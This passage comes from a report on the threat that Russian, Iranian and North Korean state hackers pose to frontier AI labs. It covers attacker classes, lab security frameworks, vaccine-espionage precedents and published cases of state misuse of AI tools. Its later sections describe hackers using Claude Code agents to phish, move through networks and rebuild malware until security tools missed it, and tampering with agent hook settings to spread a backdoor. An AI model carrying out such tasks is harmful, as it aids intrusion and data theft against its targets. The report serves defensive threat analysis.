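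RAND cites North Korea's alleged cyber budget, alongside figures for the United States and China, as evidence of how much highly resourced states invest. The passage doesn't rank the countries, though a reader could take it as putting North Korea in the top class, OC5, because RAND treats such states' highly resourced operations as equivalent to that class.

The table sorts some of the cases described earlier into attacker classes. Every placement is an inference from public information, and any case could belong one class higher if the attackers had help that remains secret.

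| Operation | Class it most resembles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iran: water controllers in the United States, 2023 | OC1 or OC2 | Many devices still had their factory password |
| North Korea: a remote IT worker who can read a company's code | OC3 | The worker is an insider |
| Russia: Yahoo, 2014–2016 | OC3, with some of OC4's advantages | Prosecutors charged four people, but the FSB protected them |
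| Iran: the Albanian government, 2021–2022 | OC3 or OC4 | The hackers stayed for 14 months, but in a weakly defended network |
| North Korea: Bybit, 2025 | OC3 or OC4 | The team went through a supplier to reach an offline wallet |
| Russia: SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | OC4 or OC5 | The SVR hid in a widely used product for about 15 months |

Headcounts give a rough idea of how many large operations a state could run. More than 100 OC4 operations a year with 100 people each would occupy over 10,000 people. North Korea's estimated 1,700–1,900 core hackers could staff 17 to 19 of these operations at a time if they did nothing else. North Korea therefore probably isn't one of the top cyber powers RAND had in mind, even if its best team can work at the OC4 level.

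The same arithmetic would exclude Russia, which had only about 1,000 state hackers by Zecurion's 2017 estimate. Since Russia was behind SolarWinds, its exclusion is hard to believe. Either the estimate is much too low, or many of the 100 people in an OC4 operation aren't hackers. There is some support for the second explanation, because RAND includes people who recruit human sources or carry out physical operations.

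Russia's record suggests that it runs OC4 operations routinely and could attempt a few at OC5. North Korea's best teams seem to reach OC4, while Iran works mostly at OC3 or below and occasionally comes close to OC4. If so, a lab at SL3 could stop most Iranian attempts to steal its weights, but it would need SL4 against the Russian services and probably against North Korea's TraderTraitor group.

### Could North Korea afford an OC5 operation?

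An OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion. Spread over three years, that is $333 million a year. RAND's figure for North Korea's annual cyber spending, which rests on a defector's estimate from 2015, is $400–800 million. The operation would therefore take up this share of the budget:

- $333 million ÷ $800 million = 42%
- $333 million ÷ $400 million = 83%

On these numbers, North Korea could pay for one such operation only by giving up much of its other hacking, including the thefts that bring in money. But the test isn't very reliable. With Zecurion's 2017 figure of $300 million for Russia, the same operation would take 111% of the budget, so the test would rule out a state more capable than North Korea.

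North Korea also has more money than it used to. Before laundering fees, the unrecovered $3.4 billion from the Binance theft would pay for three OC5 operations. An OC4 operation costs at most $10 million, or 2.5% of even the lower budget estimate, so North Korea could afford several every year.

The billions North Korea has stolen don't give it the expertise for an OC5 operation, which needs the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. That is more than half of North Korea's core hackers, even if all of them were that skilled, and training another 1,000 would take about ten years. The definition of OC5 also includes access that a state has built up over decades, which nobody can buy quickly. North Korea could buy zero-days or hire foreign specialists, but sanctions limit who will deal with it.

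AI might make up for some of this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly dangerous. The AISI test supports that, although OpenAI's models faced no active defenders in it. But an OC5 operation against a lab might also involve recruiting an employee or tampering with hardware before delivery, and a model that is good at hacking can't do either on its own.

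### Which attackers the labs plan for

In May 2025 Anthropic's strongest protections were called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic judged the security part by whether it gave strong protection against non-state attackers trying to steal model weights. The security part also covered state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods, but not those that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Anthropic also narrowed ASL-3's coverage of insiders that month. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it excluded every "state-compromised" insider and sophisticated insiders of any kind, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This probably meant that ASL-3 no longer covered a North Korean IT worker who got a job at the company.

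Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from a model that could help with weapons was large numbers of people using it without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. That argument is sensible for weapons, but it doesn't apply to a worker who wants source code to hold for ransom.

In March 2025 Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That description could fit Iran or North Korea, though Anthropic named no country.

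The version in force since 8 July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The requirements rise with the model's abilities:

- **Help with known chemical or biological weapons.** Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of weights.
- **Help with new chemical or biological weapons.** Anthropic will apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses of the model. For the industry it recommends security roughly at SL4.
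- **Automating AI research.** Anthropic will fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and keep detailed logs of its AI development. It again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, with the aim of stopping even teams backed by the strongest states.

Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the research projects. But it says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, so its own plans contain no unconditional promise to reach SL4, the level a lab would need to defend against routine Russian operations.

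Even the industry recommendation looks low for a model that automates AI research. RAND designed SL4 to withstand leading states' standard operations, but such a model would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a lab being close to fully automated AI research as a primary reason for building SL5.

Anthropic would base the security requirement on the strongest plausible attackers that aren't bound by a credible safety regime. It says participants in such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If China joined one and Russia didn't, Russia might become the attacker that determined how much security a lab needed.

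Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. SL2 isn't meant to stop an organised ransomware gang or a more capable group such as TraderTraitor.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, listed the kinds of control that high-risk models need, such as access management and independent audits, without tying them to RAND's levels. This makes it harder to tell which attackers OpenAI expected to stop. Both companies' frameworks may have changed since.

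### The SL5 draft and the NIST draft

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from several frontier labs contributed to the draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, and its threat model is an OC5 operation by an unnamed state.

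The draft would put the weights in "enclaves", small groups of machines that run only approved software, inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief who had got past every other defence. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying the 2,000-gigabyte model assumed earlier would take 23 days of uninterrupted transfer. Larger legitimate transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites.

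Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help. They propose five tiers of checks, with stricter checks for staff who work closer to the model weights. Staff in the lowest tier get only basic checks, so a North Korean applicant who wanted a salary would have the best chance of passing in a job at that tier.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July, covers only the computing environment of an AI data centre. It discusses threats such as model theft, data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) and floods of requests that shut down a service. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to separate work. Iranian drones have already damaged data-centre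 buildings, and North Korean workers gain access by being hired. Much of the threat from those two states therefore falls outside the draft.

The table compares these documents. None of them sets a separate requirement for Russia, Iran or North Korea.

| Document | Attackers it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Non-state attackers and untargeted state attacks | Targeted state attacks, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state |
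| Anthropic's own plans, July 2026 | At least those covered by ASL-3 | Any unconditional promise of SL4 |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, July 2026 | Up to the strongest states, for the most capable models | Participants in a credible safety regime |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | OC2 to OC4, depending on the model | OC5 |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No stated attacker class | A link between its controls and RAND's levels |
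| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft, March 2026 | OC5 | Measures that a lab can add quickly |
| Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, July 2026 | Types of attack rather than attackers | Buildings, power and cooling, suppliers, staff |

### Whether a defence against China covers the others

A lab that can keep out China's best hackers seems to have little reason to plan separately for other attackers to prevent the theft of model weights. RAND's scale supports this view, since each attacker class can do everything the weaker classes can, and each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. A limit on outgoing data also slows a Russian thief as much as a Chinese one.

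This argument is less convincing for recipes and source code, which researchers need outside the enclaves every day. At the speed assumed above, a few megabytes of code would take seconds to copy. Protecting recipes and code depends more on dividing up information so that few people know a whole method. A lab that spent its entire budget for defending against China on protecting the weights would leave its code exposed to Russian spies and North Korean contractors.

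The bigger problem is sabotage, which RAND's levels largely leave out. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends separate protections against tampering at SL4 and SL5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists both sabotage of training runs and theft of weights as dangers with national security implications.

A lab can close part of this gap by assuming that China might also commit sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues similarly expect states to have strong reasons either to acquire advanced AI or to stop rivals from getting it. Their draft aims to keep models secret, unaltered and available, but its building rules depend on whether a lab is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and stolen recipes. A lab could therefore spend years on a building designed to prevent weight theft and then find that it didn't meet the rules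 for sabotage.

Some measures against theft also make disruption worse. RAND wants a lab to keep its weights on a small number of closely watched systems, because each extra copy gives a thief another chance, but this also leaves a saboteur with fewer copies to destroy. At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering encryption keys, so an attacker who wiped the keys could make the weights useless to their owner. It also puts security ahead of availability. For instance, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to diagnose a breakdown, even if customers have no service.

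Ransom attacks call for a different kind of protection again. A gang that can't reach the weights can still lock a lab's payroll and email or steal customers' conversations. RAND asks for backup and recovery tools at SL1, so the basic defence against locked files is cheap and well known. Backups don't help if the gang threatens to publish what it stole, and a lab that has put its best security around the weights may have left customer records on ordinary systems.

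None of these measures would stop a missile strike. RAND's list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which could give an attacker access to the weights, but bombing a data centre would not help an attacker steal them. A lab that expects an attack on one site needs a copy of its weights at another. The SL5 draft requires each enclave to fit inside a single facility, so the copy would need a second enclave built and guarded to the same standard.

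## What the hacking of vaccine and defence research shows about AI labs

Security plans for frontier labs assume that some states will want the technology badly enough to steal it. The best test of that assumption so far is the hacking of COVID-19 research in 2020, when China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all pursued the same technology within about a year. The theft of defence research is a useful second comparison because it has gone on for much longer and investigators have published more about what the thieves took.

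### The rush for COVID-19 research

The earliest known case is Chinese. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu Zewei worked for a Shanghai company that hacked for the Chinese government. On 19 February 2020, three weeks before the World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic, he allegedly told an intelligence officer that he had broken into a research university in Texas. Three days later the officer told him to get into the mailboxes of the university's virologists and immunologists, and Xu later confirmed copying them. Italy extradited him in April 2026, so an American court may test these allegations.

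On 16 April 2020 an FBI official said the bureau had seen reconnaissance and some intrusions at American research institutions, especially those that had publicly announced COVID-19 work (Vavra, 2020, *Coronavirus scientists are big targets for foreign cyber-espionage, FBI says*). She did not attribute the activity to any country.

The Russian case became public on 16 July 2020. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its Canadian counterpart judged that APT29, also called Midnight Blizzard, had been targeting vaccine developers in Britain, Canada and the United States that year. The US National Security Agency agreed that the group belonged to Russian intelligence. The NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) calls it "highly likely" that the hackers wanted information about developing and testing vaccines. The UK government's *Advisory* (2021) names the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service,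 as responsible.

APT29 used fairly ordinary methods to break in. The hackers scanned the organisations' internet addresses for weaknesses, then used publicly available attack code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Crew Actively Targets #COVID19 Vaccine Developers*. They also sent deceptive emails. BleepingComputer notes that patches existed for all the flaws they used. Once inside, they installed custom malware. Officials suggested that the attacks hadn't been very successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*.

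Five days after that advisory, American prosecutors announced charges against two more Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes terabytes of data stolen from hundreds of victims in a campaign of more than ten years. The two men allegedly "probed for vulnerabilities" at companies working on COVID-19. Prosecutors didn't say whether they obtained any of the companies' research, according to The Washington Times (2020).

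The evidence against Iran is thinner. In April 2020 someone sent a fake email login page to a senior executive at Gilead, the American maker of the antiviral drug remdesivir, according to Claims Journal (2020). The attempt used servers that researchers had tied to Charming Kitten, also known as Mint Sandstorm (Reuters, 2020, *Iran-linked hackers recently targeted US coronavirus drugmaker, say sources*). Iran denied involvement, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the attempt worked, who ordered it or why, according to Israel Noticias. The executive handled legal and corporate affairs, so the hackers may have been more interested in supply deals than in the drug's chemistry, or may have wanted an account from which to reach others.

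In November 2020 Microsoft reported attacks on seven prominent companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States, most of them vaccine makers. It blamed two North Korean groups and Strontium, the GRU group it now calls Forest Blizzard. Strontium tried huge numbers of passwords, while one North Korean group posed as recruiters and the other as WHO staff. *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) reports that Microsoft's products blocked most of the attacks, which implies that some succeeded, but it does not state what the hackers took.

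North Korean hackers used the same recruiter trick on AstraZeneca, which was making the vaccine developed at Oxford University. They approached staff on LinkedIn and WhatsApp and sent them job descriptions containing malicious code, according to Fox Business' *Suspected North Korean hackers targeted coronavirus vaccine maker AstraZeneca*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of companies involved in vaccine development* (2020) lists five other companies, including Johnson & Johnson and Novavax.

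Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that North Korea's Lazarus hackers had breached a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine on 25 September 2020, and a government health ministry a month later. It saw them collect password hashes and map the company's network, but reported no stolen research. The malware at the ministry closely resembled tools that Lazarus had used against cryptocurrency businesses. The hackers had apparently moved to a new kind of target without building many new tools, and could presumably do the same with AI labs.

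The claim that North Korea stole from Pfizer is much weaker. In February 2021 a South Korean lawmaker, Ha Tae-keung, said he had read it in a document at a closed intelligence briefing. South Korea's spy agency confirmed that North Korea had tried to steal vaccine technology, but it called his remarks "wrong" and said it had named no company. Ha stood by his account, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea Spy Agency Says North Korea Hackers Targeted Vaccine Tech* (2021), but he had been required to hand the document back. DW's *South Korea* (2021) also describes the dispute.

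Hackers did steal Pfizer documents in one case, but from a regulator. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which was reviewing the vaccine Pfizer had developed with BioNTech, announced a breach. The hackers had opened files from the companies' application on the agency's server, and BioNTech said neither company's systems had been breached, according to CyberScoop's *Hackers breach European agency to access BioNTech, Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine files*. Some of the files then appeared online, and the agency said someone had altered them (Mezher, 2021, *Cyberattack*).

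Anonymous sources told the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies had both attacked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), according to Reuters (2021). Engadget adds that the Russians reportedly had access for more than a month and wanted to know which countries were buying the vaccine and how much.

### What the hackers got, and whether it helped

The clearest thefts in these cases were from a regulator and, if the charges against Xu are true, a university. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, American officials believed by September 2020 that foreign spies had taken little from the biotech companies they had targeted, including Moderna. Chinese hackers had turned to universities partly because they thought the data there was less well protected.

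The public record probably leaves out some successes. According to the same report, several teams from nearly all of Russia's and China's intelligence services sought vaccine data, though governments had publicly identified only one team from each country. Companies also had good reason to keep a theft quiet while they were asking the public to trust their vaccines.

Evidence that a stolen document helped anyone make a vaccine is even harder to find. Russia approved its own vaccine, later sold as Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, less than four weeks after the NCSC's accusation. The timing raised suspicions, but Arkhipov, Fedorinova and Baker (2020), in *Russia’s effort to beat the West to a COVID-19 vaccine*, had reported in July that the vaccine had already been through a first trial in 50 people. Its developer, the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, had used similar technology in an Ebola vaccine.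 Large trials were not due to start until 3 August, so Russia saved most of its time by approving the vaccine before they produced results. Stolen trial data could still have helped the institute avoid mistakes, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

Kirill Dmitriev, the head of the state fund that financed Russia's vaccine, said Russia had no need to steal because AstraZeneca was already transferring its production process to a Russian company, R-Pharm. AstraZeneca confirmed the deal. His point is reasonable for AstraZeneca's vaccine, but in July 2020 nobody knew whether that vaccine would work, and the licence gave no access to other companies' data.

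North Korea got no visible benefit from trying to steal vaccine data, and it still had no national vaccination programme when it announced its first Covid-19 outbreak in May 2022. Health experts had thought its hackers might be more interested in selling the data than using it, according to Reuters' *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine data*.

### Defence research

North Korea has been more persistent in stealing military technology. In July 2024 the FBI and other American, South Korean and British agencies published a warning about Andariel, the espionage group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. They judged that one of its main jobs was to gather information for the country's nuclear and defence programmes. The FBI's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024) gives an unusually specific list of targets, which the table below shortens.

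| Industry | What Andariel looked for |
|---|---|
| Defence | Tanks, howitzers, combat ships, submarines, torpedoes, underwater drones |
| Aerospace | Fighter aircraft, drones, missiles, missile defence, satellites, radar |
| Nuclear | Uranium processing and enrichment, waste storage, power plants, research institutes |
| Engineering | Shipbuilding, robot arms, 3D printing, metal casting, machining |

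The hackers wanted design drawings, contract specifications and bills of materials, which list every part in a product. An engineer in a weapons factory can use such documents directly. The last row of the table suggests that North Korea also wanted to learn manufacturing methods.

Andariel usually got in through known flaws in web servers and then used common password-stealing tools. Its commands contained typing errors, and its malware called Microsoft Corporation the "Microsoft Cooperation". It funds its spying with ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations, and it sometimes spied on and extorted the same victim.

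These methods worked on many companies. In December 2023 South Korean police said that Andariel had stolen about 1.2 terabytes of data, including plans for laser anti-aircraft weapons, from dozens of organisations, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Alarming’: North Korea’s hackers target South’s defence technology to fund weapons programme*. The Record's *North Korean hackers stole anti-aircraft system data from South Korean firm* reports that the police had seized servers the group used in South Korea and worked with the FBI.

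Many of the victims hadn't noticed the hacking, and others had kept quiet to protect their reputations, according to The Korea Times (2023). Three companies had paid about 470 million won (roughly $360,000) in ransoms. In a separate investigation, police found that North Korean groups had taken technical data from ten South Korean defence companies over 18 months (The Korea Daily, *North Korean hackers have stolen technical data*).

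In February 2022 US agencies said that Russian state hackers had also spent at least two years breaking into American defence contractors and had taken unclassified but sensitive information, some of it about weapons development. The closest Iranian parallel is the alleged campaign against aerospace and satellite companies.

Drones have since become a popular target. In October 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET reported that Lazarus had attacked three European defence companies, some involved in making drones. In 2026 Midnight Blizzard stole drone data, and Google described the North Korean theft from a Californian defence company involved in AI. Drones had become far more important in the war in Ukraine, where North Korean troops had also fought, so spies again seem to have followed an urgent need, although more slowly than in 2020.

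### How closely an AI lab resembles these targets

The comparison holds better for some features than for others, and the answer often depends on which of a lab's assets a state wants.

| Feature | COVID-19 vaccines | Defence research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Extreme, and for every country at once | Steady, with surges in wartime | High, but without a shared emergency |
| Size of the files | Mostly emails and documents | Mostly documents and drawings | Terabytes for weights, much less for recipes |
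| Defences | Weaker at universities | Often weak at contractors | Probably strongest around weights |
| Capacity to use the result | Good in Russia, poor in North Korea | Considerable in all three states | Two servers for weights, far more for recipes |
| Substitute | None at first, later licences and donated doses | Very little | Free models a few months behind |

The vaccine cases show that a spy agency can redirect its hackers within weeks. They don't show that it would do so for AI, because in 2020 every government faced a deadly pandemic and none had a solution. The need for better AI is less urgent, since a state can usually wait a few months for the next free model.

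An announcement by a lab could change that. Suppose a lab revealed that an unreleased model could break into networks that no earlier model had been able to, much as OpenAI's models did in the AI Security Institute's test. Russia's intelligence services would want to use the model in their own attacks and to find out which of their own networks it could break into. They would know from the announcement which lab to target. The FBI saw intrusions especially at institutions that had advertised their COVID-19 work, and labs advertise their best models heavily.

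**Size of the files.** A few mailboxes were enough for Xu's alleged employers. Andariel took 1.2 terabytes, but from "dozens" of victims. That means at least 24, so the average theft was at most 50 gigabytes, one-fortieth the size of the 2-terabyte model used as an example earlier. Taking 2 terabytes from one company that is watching for theft is much harder than taking 50 gigabytes each from many that aren't. These thefts are therefore better evidence about the danger to a lab's recipes, code and email, which are similar in size to what the hackers stole, than about the danger to its large models.

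**Defences.** Most of these attacks relied on old flaws, stolen passwords or tricking staff. A frontier lab should be better at stopping them than a university or a small defence supplier. However, the hackers may have used simple methods because those were enough, and kept their best tools for harder targets. The SVR was hiding inside SolarWinds while it scanned vaccine developers for unpatched software.

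The EMA breach suggests that AI labs' secrets could also be stolen from the organisations they share them with. Pfizer had to give its files to a regulator, where its own security could not protect them. AI labs share unreleased models or test results with outside evaluators, government institutes and cloud companies. These partners will rarely hold a copy of the weights, but they may know what a model can do, how its safeguards fail and when the lab plans to release it. If governments require labs to report more about their models, regulators will hold more of this information.

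A stolen vaccine document is a poor guide to how easily a state could use stolen model weights. The genetic sequence of the Pfizer vaccine is only 4,284 letters long, and the WHO had published it by the end of 2020. Very few countries could make the vaccine from it, because production also required specialised factories, scarce materials and staff who had done it before. A training recipe would be similarly hard to use on its own, but weights are closer to a finished product.

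Defence research falls in between. North Korea has weapons factories and decades of experience with missiles, so a stolen drawing can save its engineers some work. But the 2024 warning doesn't identify any weapon that North Korea built from Andariel's thefts. Such a link would be hard to prove from outside the country, and so would the use of a stolen AI recipe.

AI differs most from both precedents in that a free or legal substitute exists. Any state can already download a capable AI model, whereas nobody gives away submarine designs, and at the start of 2020 there was no vaccine to buy, copy or license.

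Still, substitutes don't remove every reason to hack. By the time Russian hackers reportedly got into the EMA, Russia probably had both its own vaccine and the AstraZeneca deal. The hackers wanted to know who was buying Pfizer's vaccine, which was useful to a competing seller and which they couldn't learn from any other source. Similarly, a Russian ministry can use a free model to write code, but not to find out what the Pentagon is buying from OpenAI or what an unreleased model can do.

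### What to expect in a rush for AI

The vaccine cases suggest that if a lab developed something these states urgently needed, hacking attempts would follow within weeks, probably from several states at once. The first attempts would probably use fake job offers, stolen passwords and flaws in unpatched servers, and would target researchers' email and the lab's partners as well as the lab itself.

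The same cases give much less reason to expect that attempts to steal from AI labs would succeed. Most of the known attacks on vaccine companies led to no confirmed theft, and no public evidence links any stolen file to a vaccine that a patient received. Iran and North Korea, at least, would probably also struggle to turn a stolen training recipe into a working model. Weights are different because a thief who got all of them out would already have most of a working product. But none of the vaccine or defence cases comes close to the theft of a single file as large and closely guarded as a model's weights.

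## The public record of activity involving AI companies

Nobody has publicly confirmed that Russia, Iran or North Korea has stolen a frontier lab's weights or recipes. Companies have published many cases of state hackers using AI products, and a few in which hackers tampered with AI tools or with software that labs rely on. In 2020, governments took only months to accuse foreign hackers of targeting vaccine developers, but they have made no similar accusation about frontier labs.

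The table sorts the cases into five kinds. "None known" means no company or government had publicly confirmed a case by early December 2026. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres were physical attacks, so they don't fit any of the five.

| Kind of activity | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a lab's product for hacking | Midnight Blizzard, with Claude | APT42, with Gemini; others with Claude | Kimsuky, with ChatGPT |
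| Tampering with AI tools on victims' machines | None known | None known | Claude Code settings at cryptocurrency firms (suspected) |
| Compromising software that labs depend on | None known | None known | The axios package, which OpenAI used |
| Breaking into a lab | None known | None known | None known, apart from the axios malware that ran at OpenAI |
| Stealing weights or recipes | None known | None known | None known |

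### How Midnight Blizzard used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed case. It covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including by a group that behaved like Russian state spies. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR's hackers. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) adds that Microsoft had tied the same activity to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

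Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some appeared only in the hackers' plans or scouting, so the total is not a count of victims. It also looks low, because the hackers scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

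The hackers wrote instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used them to automate most of the work. The AI researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. Inside a victim's network, it ran commands, collected passwords and moved from one machine to another. It also extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The hackers chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the instructions.

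The hackers got in mainly through device code phishing. Some email services let people sign in on one device by typing a short code into a web page on another. The hackers started a sign-in on their own machine and tricked the victim into entering the code, which signed that machine in to the victim's account. The page was genuine, so the victim had little reason to be suspicious. In this campaign, the hackers stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

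The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, which offered them malware disguised as a technical fix. The group was particularly interested in guests connected to Ukraine, such as officials and drone makers.

AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. If one could, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware and tried again until it went undetected. Detecting a hacking group's tools normally slows the group down, because it has to spend time making new ones. Anthropic thinks attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders. It gives no timings, so it's hard to judge how close this group came to doing that.

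The drone thefts are the most relevant to an AI lab. The hackers copied mailboxes from at least two component makers and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days reverse-engineering the system with Claude's help and recovered its design, parts list, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A spy agency that stole a lab's source code could use a model in the same way to understand what it had stolen.

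The case supports the argument that access to models is worth more to these states than the models' weights. The group ran the whole campaign with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more powerful Mythos or Fable models.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the group. Microsoft had described part of the campaign, the hotel Wi-Fi method, in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its findings. It is unclear whether this led Anthropic to the accounts. In another case, a tip from investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

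The public record also includes very little about scale. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts Midnight Blizzard used, how many requests it made, or how long it used Claude before losing access. Martin notes that Anthropic also gives no wider figures on the misuse it detects. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't evidence of how common such activity is or how many state hacking groups use Claude.

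It is also unclear how much difference Claude made. Anthropic tries to assess how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but has no comparison with what the same hackers would have done without it. The SVR broke into SolarWinds years before any of these models existed. The hackers in Anthropic's cases mostly used familiar methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and the main change was that fewer people could do more of this work.

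Stolen access makes this activity even harder to count. Many companies use a lab's models through an API key, a long password that lets their software send requests. A hacker with someone else's key gets free computing, and the requests appear to come from the paying customer. A lab's statistics might therefore never distinguish a state hacker using a stolen key from a legitimate customer. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that Google has seen victims of stolen model access lose more than $100,000 a day. Thieves who resell the access at a discount would earn less than that, but the business is still more profitable than the grey-market figures for Russia suggested.

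### Iranian and North Korean users

In September 2026 Google described how APT42, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was using Gemini and other models. The group already used AI to research people and draft phishing messages. It has since begun using models to help build its attack infrastructure, and has experimented with reverse-engineering software licensing systems to get around corporate defences, according to Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations*. It is unclear from this description whether the experiments worked. Google blocked the accounts it found.

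Other Iranians used Claude to build a malicious Firefox extension that collected people's identities from social networks, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). This fits Iran's long-standing interest in watching dissidents better than it fits any plan to acquire AI technology.

OpenAI and Microsoft had seen simpler uses earlier. In February 2024 they announced that they had closed accounts belonging to hackers from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, who had mostly asked for help with research, phishing messages and basic code. That October, OpenAI said that CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian group behind the attacks on water controllers, had asked ChatGPT about default passwords for industrial equipment. OpenAI thought the answers added little to what the group could have found without AI.

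AI has become more useful to Iran since then. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) judges that AI has almost certainly improved Iran's hacking, propaganda and surveillance but hasn't fundamentally changed how the country fights. No published Iranian case is nearly as automated as the Midnight Blizzard campaign, though Iranian hackers may have been better at avoiding notice.

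In the published cases, North Korean hackers use AI mainly to steal cryptocurrency. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a state-backed group that uses AI against developers of blockchain software. Hutchins suspects that its members may have started as fraudulent IT workers before turning to malware. Genians found much more basic use of ChatGPT in logs from the Kimsuky group.

All of these cases involve misuse of AI companies' products rather than intrusion into their systems. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist of Google says it is now safe to assume that all hacking groups use AI in some way. If he is right, finding another state group with a chatbot account is almost no evidence of whether that state wants to steal a model.

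### Altered settings in Claude Code

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a more unusual case. A suspected North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had broken into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe and used the companies' own copies of Claude Code against them. The group is unrelated to Russia's Midnight Blizzard.

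The attack began with fake recruiters. Their profile pictures carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated images, according to CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026). The recruiters invited people to a fake meeting site that offered a malicious "fix", much as in the FaceStealer scheme. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that Google thinks language models probably wrote some of the code behind this trick.

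Once inside, the hackers went to the company's code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep their work. Claude Code reads a settings file stored there, which teams are meant to share so that everyone has the same settings. Cornelißen explains that this file can contain "hooks", commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as when someone starts a session. The hackers changed the file so that starting Claude Code downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. Programmers who then opened the project in Claude Code could infect their own computers.

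The hackers needed permission to change the repository, so the trick helps them spread through a company they have already got into. They didn't need a flaw in Claude Code, and they didn't break into Anthropic.

A hacker who had fooled one engineer at an AI lab could use an altered settings file for a programming agent to reach that engineer's colleagues. These agents can often read local files, run commands and connect to outside services (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra 2026), and a lab's repositories contain parts of its recipes. Labs know their tools well and may check such files carefully, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

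Google's account has large gaps. Google describes the group only as "suspected" North Korean and doesn't name any victims or say how much the group stole. Cornelißen adds that Google doesn't say which kind of hook the hackers used or how to recognise the backdoor.

### The axios package and OpenAI

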